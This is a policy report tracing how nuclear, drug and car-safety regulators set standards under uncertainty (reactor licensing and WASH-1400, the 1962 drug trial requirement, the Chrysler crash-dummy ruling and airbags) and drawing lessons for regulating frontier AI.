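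An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. If the committee misses its December target, manufacturers will wait longer or seek approval case by case. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can usually release their models even if a standard is late.

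## Nuclear power: licensing reactors before their risk could be calculated

Aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion target from a known accident rate. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no such rate when it began licensing private reactors in the 1950s, because there were no commercial reactors yet. The government did not publish a detailed estimate of how likely a reactor was to melt down until around 1975, when about 50 commercial reactors were already running in the United States.

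In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two jobs, to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the technology was too new for universal standards, so the AEC judged each application separately. It issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose an undue risk, and it could postpone unresolved questions until the company applied for an operating licence. The chairman of the AEC's outside advisory panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

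That year a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit. The panel reported that it had too little information to say the reactor could run there safely. The AEC voted three to one to issue the permit anyway and added the word "conditional" to it. One commissioner explained that waiting for assurance might delay an important programme. The two-step system gave researchers time to answer safety questions, but a company that had already paid for a plant had much more to lose from a refusal.

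### Assuming the worst

The AEC's main tool was the design-basis accident. Regulators specified a severe accident, however unlikely, and the applicant had to show that the plant would withstand it without endangering the public. Plants need emergency cooling, for example, because reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and will melt without water. According to course notes from MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, the designer of the emergency cooling system must assume that the largest coolant pipe breaks completely, outside power fails at the same moment, and one more component fails in the worst possible place.

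Regulators then added safety margins by making pessimistic assumptions. To limit routine releases of radiation, for example, the AEC calculated the dose to an imaginary person who stood at the plant's boundary day and night all year. Most plants met the limit easily. In 1968, their liquid releases were typically under 3% of the permitted level and their gas releases under 1%.

Regulators also required several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, describes sealed metal cladding around the fuel, a steel cooling system around the cladding, and a containment building around the cooling system. Backup pumps and power supplies protect these barriers. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the NRC, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that people had not always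 used the term consistently.

The AEC also used distance as a protection, informally ruling out reactors inside cities. During the 1960s it became more willing to accept suburban sites and relied more on safety equipment.

An applicant could meet all these requirements without calculating the chance of a disaster. But regulators still needed a rough idea of probability to decide which accidents were credible enough to include.

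Congress dealt with the remaining risk partly through insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry an unlimited government guarantee.

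### Early estimates and an unwelcome test

The AEC did try to calculate the risk. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 report that estimated a worst-case accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts, who thought the chance of such an accident was around one in a million per reactor per year. For a mid-1960s update, one contractor used the limited operating data and concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The AEC did not publish the update.

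A few years later, General Electric estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at about one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff estimated it at one in 1,000. An AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". If the AEC had made licences depend on such calculations, it would have rewarded the applicants with the most optimistic analysts.

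The older method was also weak, because companies were ordering much larger reactors than anyone had run. Operating experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less, but between 1963 and 1969 the AEC permitted 38 reactors bigger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, which was itself still under construction. In 1966 experts realised that molten fuel in a large reactor might break through the containment building, which they had counted on to hold in any accident, so public safety now depended much more on emergency cooling.

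Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971 on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed through a break in the pipe without reaching the core. The apparatus differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result did not show that real systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the methods engineers had used to predict they would work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the tests quiet. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. This let the AEC widen the safety margin before it had settled the technical question. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and changed the rules only slightly, but the AEC lost a good deal of credibility.

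### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk properly. Many officials hoped he would show the public that reactors were safe. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and involved about 60 people. They could not measure the risk directly because reactors of this type had run for only some 200 reactor-years. No fuel had melted in that time, but a record that short can rule out only melting rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

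Rasmussen's team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment, which combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the faults that could cause it.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a small leak occurs once in 100 years, and two pumps can each replace the lost water. Each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other. The operators also misread the situation and turn the water off one time in 1,000. The fault tree for "no water reaches the core" gives

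(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

and the event tree multiplies this by the frequency of the leak:

0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011, or about one core melt in 91,000 years.

If containment then fails one time in ten, a large release happens about once in 900,000 years. Even if the inputs are rough, an engineer can use the calculation to compare safety measures. A third pump would reduce the risk of a melt by only 9%, whereas halving the operators' error rate would reduce it by 45%.

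For real reactors, the team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, about 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that experts had long repeated. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. But the team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor per year, and said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to cause that many early deaths.

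### The Lewis review

The team said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which would put the core melt rate between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000. Critics doubted that the estimates were that precise, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause. They also called the team's report "inscrutable" and said its executive summary described the contents poorly.

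Science Applications, Inc. argued in its industry-side *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also judged the study's error range too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the results were less precise than the study had indicated.

Lewis's group nevertheless found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The group complained that the agency's priorities still did not reflect the findings on small leaks and human error. The NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank hazards, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis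 for a decision.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not clearly show the leak. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it to a very low flow, and about half the core melted.

Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. They had spent years on that case and much less time on the small failures that Rasmussen's team had identified, and their planning had not prepared the operators for a small break. Similar malfunctions had also occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and learned from them.

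The layers of protection still limited the harm. Containment held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Afterwards the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, set up an office to study operating data and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles.

### Safety goals, three decades on

The NRC did not say how much risk was acceptable until 1986, when it adopted two numerical goals. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Rasmussen's team had put an American's yearly chance of accidental death at one in 1,600, which would make the first limit about one in 1.6 million a year.

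The policy statement that set these goals was not a regulation, but it influenced later decisions, including how the NRC judged whether an improvement to an existing plant was worth requiring.

The NRC was slow to bring risk calculations into its rules. In the 1980s, it thought the true chance of a core melt could be ten times higher or lower than the estimates. In 1995, after better studies, it adopted a policy of using the calculations widely, partly to find requirements that were stricter than necessary. It still gave defence in depth priority over the calculations. In 1997, the commissioners required a water spray system inside the containment of a new Westinghouse design, even though the plant was safe enough without it according to the calculations.

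### The cost of caution

Industry critics say this approach made nuclear power needlessly expensive. In a 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, consultants argued that the NRC failed to separate important safety issues from trivial ones and was making nuclear power too expensive to compete. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, accepted that the agency might be imposing some costs that safety did not justify.

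Licensing times and plant costs rose sharply over time. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a permit in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960. The plant cost about $39 million, or roughly $220 per kilowatt. Seabrook's owners in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and received their licence in 1990. That plant cost over $6 billion, or more than $5,200 per kilowatt, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison does not isolate the cost of safety rules, because Seabrook also faced years of litigation and protests, and neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. Walker and Wellock attribute the difference to a mixture of technological, administrative and political changes.

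In the 1960s, General Electric wanted to replace the AEC's worst-case method with probabilities, and warned, correctly, that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps. But it also wanted designers to assume that emergency cooling would prevent major core damage, so that containment would not have to withstand a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the operators throttled the emergency cooling, and the containment building protected the public. The critics were right that a list of worst cases can direct money to the wrong hazards, but the accident also showed why a regulator might keep a safety layer that calculations suggest is unnecessary.

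In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, according to the American Nuclear Society. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 study by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that current reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warns that poorly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

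### What reactor engineers knew that AI developers do not

Some of the AEC's approach already has counterparts in AI. When Anthropic could not rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, it made a conservative assumption and gave the model stronger safeguards. A regulator could also require developers to plan for specified worst cases, such as a thief copying a model or a user removing its safeguards.

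But engineers could list with some confidence the worst accidents a reactor could have. Rasmussen's team knew where the radioactive material in a plant was and which physical processes could melt the fuel. The team could not prove that its list was complete, but it knew that any large release required the fuel to melt, and engineers could build barriers around the fuel.

Catastrophes involving frontier models have no such common step. A model might help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or it might cause damage while acting on its own. Developers cannot predict a larger model's abilities from known laws, and a model has no pumps or valves with recorded failure rates to put into a fault tree. People who want to misuse a model will also look for routes the developer did not list. The AEC prepared for the wrong leak even though it had well-understood physics and faced no such opponent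 in pipe and valve failures.

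## Medicines: a law that required trials before defining them

The Atomic Energy Commission let its own experts judge how much evidence was enough, but for medicines, Congress specified the kind of evidence required by law before most companies could supply it. From 1962, American drug makers had to show that a new drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They had tested few of the drugs then on sale that way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not define the phrase until 1970.

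### Safe but possibly useless

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company broke the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to file evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could start selling. The FDA could not refuse a drug merely because it didn't work. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, for example, applied to sell Lutrexin for period pain, premature labour and threatened miscarriage. The FDA told the company that its studies were not controlled well enough to support these claims, but let the application take effect in 1953.

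Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over prices. Doctors told his subcommittee that companies relied on case reports and physicians' impressions. One professor pointed out that doctors had trusted leeches for centuries on that sort of evidence. If 70 of every 100 patients with some infection recover within a week whatever they take, a doctor who gives 100 of them a useless drug will see about 70 recoveries and may well conclude that it works. Only a comparison with similar patients who did not take the drug would reveal the mistake.

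The bill might still have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Global Health NOW recounts that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by pressing for more data, although the company had given it to some American doctors for experimental use. The problem with thalidomide was safety, and the FDA had been able to block its sale under the old law, but the scandal helped to pass a law whose largest change concerned effectiveness.

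### What Congress wrote in 1962

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell one if the FDA had not objected. The FDA now had to refuse approval if there was no "substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effects claimed on its label. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts that would allow such experts to fairly conclude that the drug worked.

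The Senate committee had considered requiring most experts to agree that a drug worked. It decided instead that a claim could succeed if sound investigations supported it, even when experts disagreed. Even the industry accepted the need for evidence. Eugene Beesley, the president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, told the subcommittee that makers should have to submit substantial evidence of a drug's effects before selling it.

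Congress had therefore set a legal consequence and roughly described the test, but had not specified an exact method or a threshold. After a two-year grace period, the requirement also applied to most drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938.

The FDA announced rules on effectiveness in June 1963, but they did not define an adequate trial. For several years its practice was inconsistent. In 1964 it let companies advertise older drugs based on well-documented clinical experience, and its officials assured the industry that such experience would count in judging whether those drugs worked. A July 1969 draft report on the agency found that companies were confused about what studies the FDA wanted and that its divisions asked for different things.

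### Four thousand drugs under review

The FDA lacked the staff to check the older drugs itself. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each. The panels spent two years on about 4,000 products from 237 companies, according to *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), a ruling of the federal district court in Delaware. They could draw on published research, the companies' data and their members' experience, so they did not insist on controlled trials.

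The panels still found that 70% of the roughly 16,500 claims companies made for these drugs lacked substantial evidence, according to the US Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning* (1973). Only 434 drugs, or roughly one in nine, were effective for every use on the label. But the panels rated only about 7% of the products ineffective outright, so most drugs had some effect, but companies claimed too much for them.

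The Academy blamed a national shortage of clinical facilities and experienced investigators, rather than indifference to evidence among the companies. The manufacturers' association made the same point in court, adding that many researchers had no interest in testing old drugs that doctors already trusted. The FDA gave companies six months to produce better evidence for a "possibly effective" drug and twelve for a "probably effective" one, and sometimes extended these deadlines.

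### Panalba and the first definition

Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba combined two drugs in one capsule. The Academy's experts concluded unanimously that it was ineffective as a combination, and noted that one ingredient often caused rashes and liver problems. Upjohn replied that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had received 750 million doses since 1957. It submitted 54 documents, in which the FDA found three partially controlled studies but no adequate ones. Upjohn, which had been selling the drug for twelve years, said a proper study would take about two years.

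On 19 September 1969 the FDA published an order to take Upjohn's drug Panalba and its sister products off the market. It published its first definition of an adequate and well-controlled trial the same day, so Upjohn had not seen the detailed rules before it was told that it had failed them.

Two courts disagreed about whether this was fair. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), the Delaware court blocked the definition that January because the FDA had not let the industry comment first. The definition put more than 2,000 products at risk, and the court found that it demanded more than the FDA had before. Weeks later, in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the order against Upjohn, reasoning that the definition only spelled out what Congress had already written and that the FDA had been asking Upjohn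 for evidence since 1966. It also held that a drug's popularity with doctors was not, by itself, substantial evidence.

The FDA put out a new draft in February, received 18 comments, and issued the final regulation on 8 May 1970. It had become more flexible:

| | September 1969 | May 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| What a trial could compare the drug with | A placebo, another effective drug, or records of past patients | The same, or no treatment |
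| Studies without full controls | Not acceptable as evidence | Acceptable only in support of controlled studies |
| Exceptions | No waiver in the definition | The FDA could waive any criterion for a particular study |

Under the final version, a trial needed a clear objective, suitable patients, comparable groups and a way of assigning patients that minimised bias. Its report had to explain how the researchers measured the results, limited bias and analysed the data.

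The regulation did not mention randomisation, and it set no minimum number of patients or level of statistical confidence. These choices strongly affect whether a trial can show that a drug works. If 80% of patients recover on a drug and 70% recover without it, a trial with 100 patients in each group gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the drug may do nothing. With 400 in each group, the interval is about 4 to 16 points. The FDA had described a fair comparison but left the companies and its own reviewers to work out how large it had to be.

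The Delaware court upheld the new regulation in October 1970. The court called the criteria minimal, since a study could meet all of them and still be bad science.

### How a vague rule limits enforcement

Hynson, the maker of Lutrexin, took its case to the Supreme Court. During the Academy's review, the company had sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later submitted more data, but the FDA found none of the evidence adequate and withdrew approval without a hearing.

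In 1973 the Court accepted that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly failed the regulation. Otherwise the agency would have had to hold a hearing on every doubtful product, and the Court thought the agency could never have finished reviewing them. The Court also rejected Hynson's argument that general acceptance among doctors could replace controlled studies.

But the Court allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing only when a company's evidence failed the precise parts of the regulation. An official can easily check whether a report contains a summary of its methods of analysis. Whether the patients were "suitable" is a matter of judgement, so a company might be entitled to argue the point at a hearing. Hynson won a hearing on its own evidence. Justice Powell agreed with that result, but doubted whether the FDA could fairly refuse a hearing on a drug that doctors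 had used for two decades.

A legislature can therefore enact a broad duty before anyone has defined the test, but the regulator may have to enforce it slowly, case by case, until it writes a more exact standard. Enforcement against Panalba and Lutrexin took most of a decade, while patients kept taking the drugs. According to the FDA, thousands of prescription products eventually left the market or changed their labels.

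### Spreading a method that already existed

The law worked mainly by placing the burden of proof on the maker. Before 1962, a company could sell a drug without evidence that it worked. Afterwards, companies had to pay for controlled trials before selling a new drug, which gave them a reason to hire statisticians and train doctors to run the trials. Hospitals and universities had steady customers for that work. Global Health NOW credits the requirement with an explosion in the number of clinical trials.

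Controlled trials existed before Congress required them, however. In 1948 British researchers published a randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, in 107 patients with tuberculosis. After six months, 7% of those on the drug had died, compared with 27% of the others. The trial's statistician, Austin Bradford Hill, is the scientist the Sixth Circuit quoted against Upjohn as saying that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers". The FDA was already using the idea of a controlled study when it criticised Lutrexin in the early 1950s. It also took over testing standards that medical bodies such as the American Medical Association had run voluntarily.

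By the late 1960s the method was about twenty years old, but the Academy could still find little convincing evidence for many common uses of drugs. Knowing how to run a good trial had not been enough to make companies run one. It is harder to say how much of the later growth the law caused, because medical science was advancing anyway and some companies would have adopted better trials without it. The complaints of 1969 show that the law also did little to quickly relieve the shortage of investigators.

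Congress could require evidence that a drug works because researchers already knew how to get it, which limits the law as a precedent for AI. Randomised studies of people using AI models do exist, and a law that made release depend on them would give every developer a reason to pay for them. But when the FDA defined an adequate trial, the manufacturers' association largely agreed that the principles were sound and objected mostly to applying them to old drugs. Experts on AI agree on much less. A drug trial also looks for a benefit common enough to show up in a few hundred patients, whereas an AI developer would have to show that a rare catastrophe will not happen.

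### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. That figure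 excludes any effect on safety, which he treated elsewhere.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain, and set out several other possible causes. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and one economist told Congress that this would have reduced the number of new drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety tests had become more elaborate and expensive for scientific reasons. The FDA's commissioner argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and noted that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany.

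The FDA had earlier given a different answer, that the missing drugs were unimportant, but the evidence for this is weak. Most academic lists of important new drugs also showed a decline, and new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 had a 20% share of drug sales, compared with 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. Peltzman checked ratings from hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. This agrees fairly well with the Academy's 7%, but these experts, like the Academy's panels, had to judge many older drugs without good trials. The law's clearest benefit was probably more accurate labels for doctors, which a count of new drugs does not measure.

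The comparison with Britain is the strongest evidence that the law reduced innovation. In 1960–61 companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain, but in 1966–71 they introduced only 0.52 times as many. British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, so fear of another disaster should have affected Britain at least as much, and a shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries. American introductions fell by 54% relative to Britain, while Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% over the same years. He thought the 54% estimate was too low because the cost of meeting American rules also discouraged companies from developing drugs for Britain.

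Neither figure separates the effect of requiring trials from the effect of leaving them undefined. Peltzman's American data end in 1970, the year the FDA finished its definition, so for almost the whole period companies had to guess what the agency would accept. The amendments also gave the FDA new control over how companies tested drugs on people, which may have caused some of the delay.

Regulators can sometimes reduce delay without dropping the trials. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later reassessment, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The first Covid-19 vaccines the FDA authorised that year had still gone through randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

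## Cars: a crash standard sent back because of its test dummy

In 1962 Congress required drug trials without saying how to run them, but four years later it gave the car safety regulator less discretion. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required every federal standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The government had less than five months to issue its first standards and had to base them on existing ones, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). New and revised standards were due a year later. A manufacturer that sold cars in breach of a standard faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per car, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations.

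One of the first standards, number 208, required seat belts, but few people wore them. In July 1969 the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore proposed "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything. In practice that meant airbags, which no manufacturer yet sold. Belt use was still low in the early 1970s, when about 20–30% of occupants used lap belts and only 1–5% used a lap and shoulder belt together.

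### What the dummy had to measure

The rule NHTSA completed in March 1971 let manufacturers choose the device and limited the forces on a dummy. As amended, it required that by August 1975 every new car pass a 30 mph crash into a fixed barrier, both head-on and at an angle, a 20 mph blow from the side and a rollover. Instruments inside the dummy recorded the results. Its chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the force of gravity, except for very brief peaks, and the load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds.

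The limit for the head was a score of 1,000, which combined the severity of a blow with its length:

score = duration in seconds × (average acceleration in g)^2.5

The car's score was the highest score for any stretch of the crash. If a dummy's head averages 55 g for 36 thousandths of a second, the score is about 808 and the car passes. A second dummy, built slightly differently, might record 10% more acceleration in an identical crash. The score would then be about 1,025, and the same car would fail.

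NHTSA's rule allowed such differences because it defined the dummy by an SAE document, J963, which described a human-shaped device in general terms and left much of the design to whoever built it.

### What the court decided

Four car makers and an association of importers challenged the rule. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with NHTSA on the airbag but not on the test dummy.

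The manufacturers argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The court disagreed, because Congress had passed the Act to make the industry develop safer cars. Congress had also rejected an industry amendment that would have tied standards to feasible devices and test methods. Under the manufacturers' reading, NHTSA could never require an improvement that they had not already chosen to make. The agency could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could make companies spend more on safety research than they wanted to. It could also extend a deadline if the work took longer than expected.

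The dummy failed the requirement of objective terms. The court said that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instruments and not on anyone's opinion. It took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that was defending the rule in court but had itself complained about the dummy. The judges found three faults:

- the neck could be stiff, flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head;
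- two dummies could both meet the specification and still give widely different chest readings;
- nobody had specified the thickness of the head's covering or how it should respond to a blow.

The court did not put a figure on the variation, and had little need to, because NHTSA had conceded the point. When the agency proposed the dummy in 1970, it warned that the results might not be fully reproducible, but it kept the specification because nothing more complete existed. The SAE committee responsible for J963 said in 1971 that people should use it only as a guide because it was meant for research.

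NHTSA promised to publish a better dummy specification later. Until then, it would not hold a failed government test against a manufacturer whose own tests were sound, if differences between the dummies explained the conflicting results. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and whether the dummies were to blame. The court held that NHTSA could require a company to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. It struck out the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the passive protection requirement until a reasonable time after issuing a new one.

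Judge William Miller dissented. In his view, only the limits had to be objective, and anyone can measure against 60 g. NHTSA could settle the details of the dummy later, with the industry's help, as long as it did so a reasonable time before the deadline. He warned that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save many lives.

The majority had the better argument about engineering. Companies design restraints by crashing cars with dummies in them, so they need a reliable dummy from the start. But Miller was right about the remedy. The deadline was still more than two and a half years away, and the court could have set a date for the new dummy without leaving the rest of the rule open-ended.

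*Chrysler* is the closest American precedent for the dispute over frontier AI. Under its reasoning, a regulator could demand safeguards that no developer has built, but could not enforce a pass mark on a test whose result depends on who runs it. The precedent is narrow, however, because the court was interpreting the words "objective terms" in one statute, and it expressly left open whether the rule was unconstitutionally vague. A law without those words would face only the looser fair notice doctrine. The court also did not decide whether the dummy predicted human injury well, a question that became important 20 years later.

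### A new dummy, and cars that would not start

NHTSA adopted a properly specified dummy, the Hybrid II, in August 1973, eight months after the ruling. It was based on a General Motors design. The regulation set out its construction in detailed drawings and required laboratories to check each dummy's parts in standard tests before using it.

NHTSA allowed a more lifelike successor, the Hybrid III, from 1986 and made it the only dummy for the standard from September 1997. In one check of the dummy, a technician drops its head from 14.8 inches, and the peak acceleration must be between 225 and 275 g. Two heads that pass can therefore differ by about a fifth in that test, so in practice "identical results" came to mean results within a known tolerance.

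Even a detailed specification for a test device does not guarantee that anyone can build it. NHTSA (2025) reported that no chest jacket made for its small female dummy since 2000 had met the official specification.

NHTSA had offered manufacturers a temporary alternative to passive protection, an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit let this option stand because inspectors could check the belts under an older standard for features such as width and breaking strength. With passive protection delayed by the earlier ruling, the interlock became the only way to comply from August 1973. Drivers hated it, even though its test was more reliable than the one for passive protection, and in 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself a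 veto over future rules of this kind.

### The Supreme Court and compulsory airbags

By then the dummy was no longer the main obstacle, but passive protection took another 15 years to reach every new car:

| Date | Decision | Deadline for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | NHTSA postpones the requirement | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends it, expecting public resistance | None; he proposes a trial of up to 500,000 cars |
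| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it | Model years 1982 to 1984, largest cars first |
| April 1981 | Under a new administration, NHTSA delays it | September 1982 for large cars |
| October 1981 | NHTSA repeals it | None |
| June 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the repeal | NHTSA must reconsider |
| July 1984 | NHTSA issues a new rule | Phased in from September 1986, all cars by September 1989 |
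| 1991 | Congress requires airbags specifically | Cars by September 1997, light trucks by September 1998 |

NHTSA repealed the rule because manufacturers had changed how they planned to comply. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic seat belts in about 99%. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the agency said it could no longer be sure that the rule's benefits would justify its cost of about $1 billion.

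In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in withdrawing a safety rule, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Five of the nine justices also thought it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. The Court accepted that serious uncertainty can justify withdrawing a rule, but said an agency that does so for this reason must still explain what the evidence shows and, generally, why it is not looking for more.

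### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1980 it had lowered the estimate to 9,000 a year once all cars had it. Because old cars stay on the road, each year's delay in equipping new ones eventually leads to about as many additional deaths as a fully equipped fleet would prevent in a year. On the 1980 forecast, the 14-year delay from the August 1975 deadline to September 1989 would have led to about 126,000 additional deaths.

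That figure is probably much too high. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review of the early airbags, says that they reduced a driver's risk of death by 11% across all crashes. The agency estimated that airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2007, when most cars had them. At that rate, 14 years of delay led to about 39,000 deaths. The true number may be between the two, because far more people wore seat belts by 2007, so airbags saved fewer lives than they would have earlier. Only a small part of the loss came from the dummy ruling, since most of the delay came later, from worries about public opinion and the industry's finances.

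Airbags also killed people. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) confirms 296 such deaths by January 2009, compared with an estimated 28,244 lives saved. Of the dead, 191 were children, most of them unbelted or improperly restrained, and 29 were infants in rear-facing seats. Many of the drivers who died were short women who sat close to the wheel. In some of the crashes, the car's speed changed by less than 10 mph.

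The crash test helped cause these deaths. Manufacturers had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so they made airbags that inflated with great force. By the 1990s the dummy was reliable enough for two laboratories to get similar results, but it represented only some of the people who sat in the front seat. This was a failure of construct validity, the issue the court had left open in 1972.

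Regulators had some warning of the danger to children sitting out of position, which the federal appeals court in Washington considered in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). The court upheld the rule partly because newer airbags would inflate more gently at first. It also said that a regulator relying on simulated crashes must watch what happens on the road and change the standard if necessary.

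NHTSA tracked deaths caused by airbags but was slow to change its test. It confirmed the first death of a child from a passenger airbag in 1993. By November 1996, it had counted 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child, while passenger airbags had saved an estimated 164 people. The following year it let manufacturers use a gentler test, and they made airbags less powerful. In frontal crashes, children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die with the new airbags than with the old ones. In 2000 the agency added tests with dummies representing small women and children.

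### Driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars have no agreed equivalent of the crash dummy. A human driving test is short because the examiner can assume that anyone who drives well for half an hour will also recognise a child or a fallen tree. Software might complete the same route perfectly and then fail at something people find easy.

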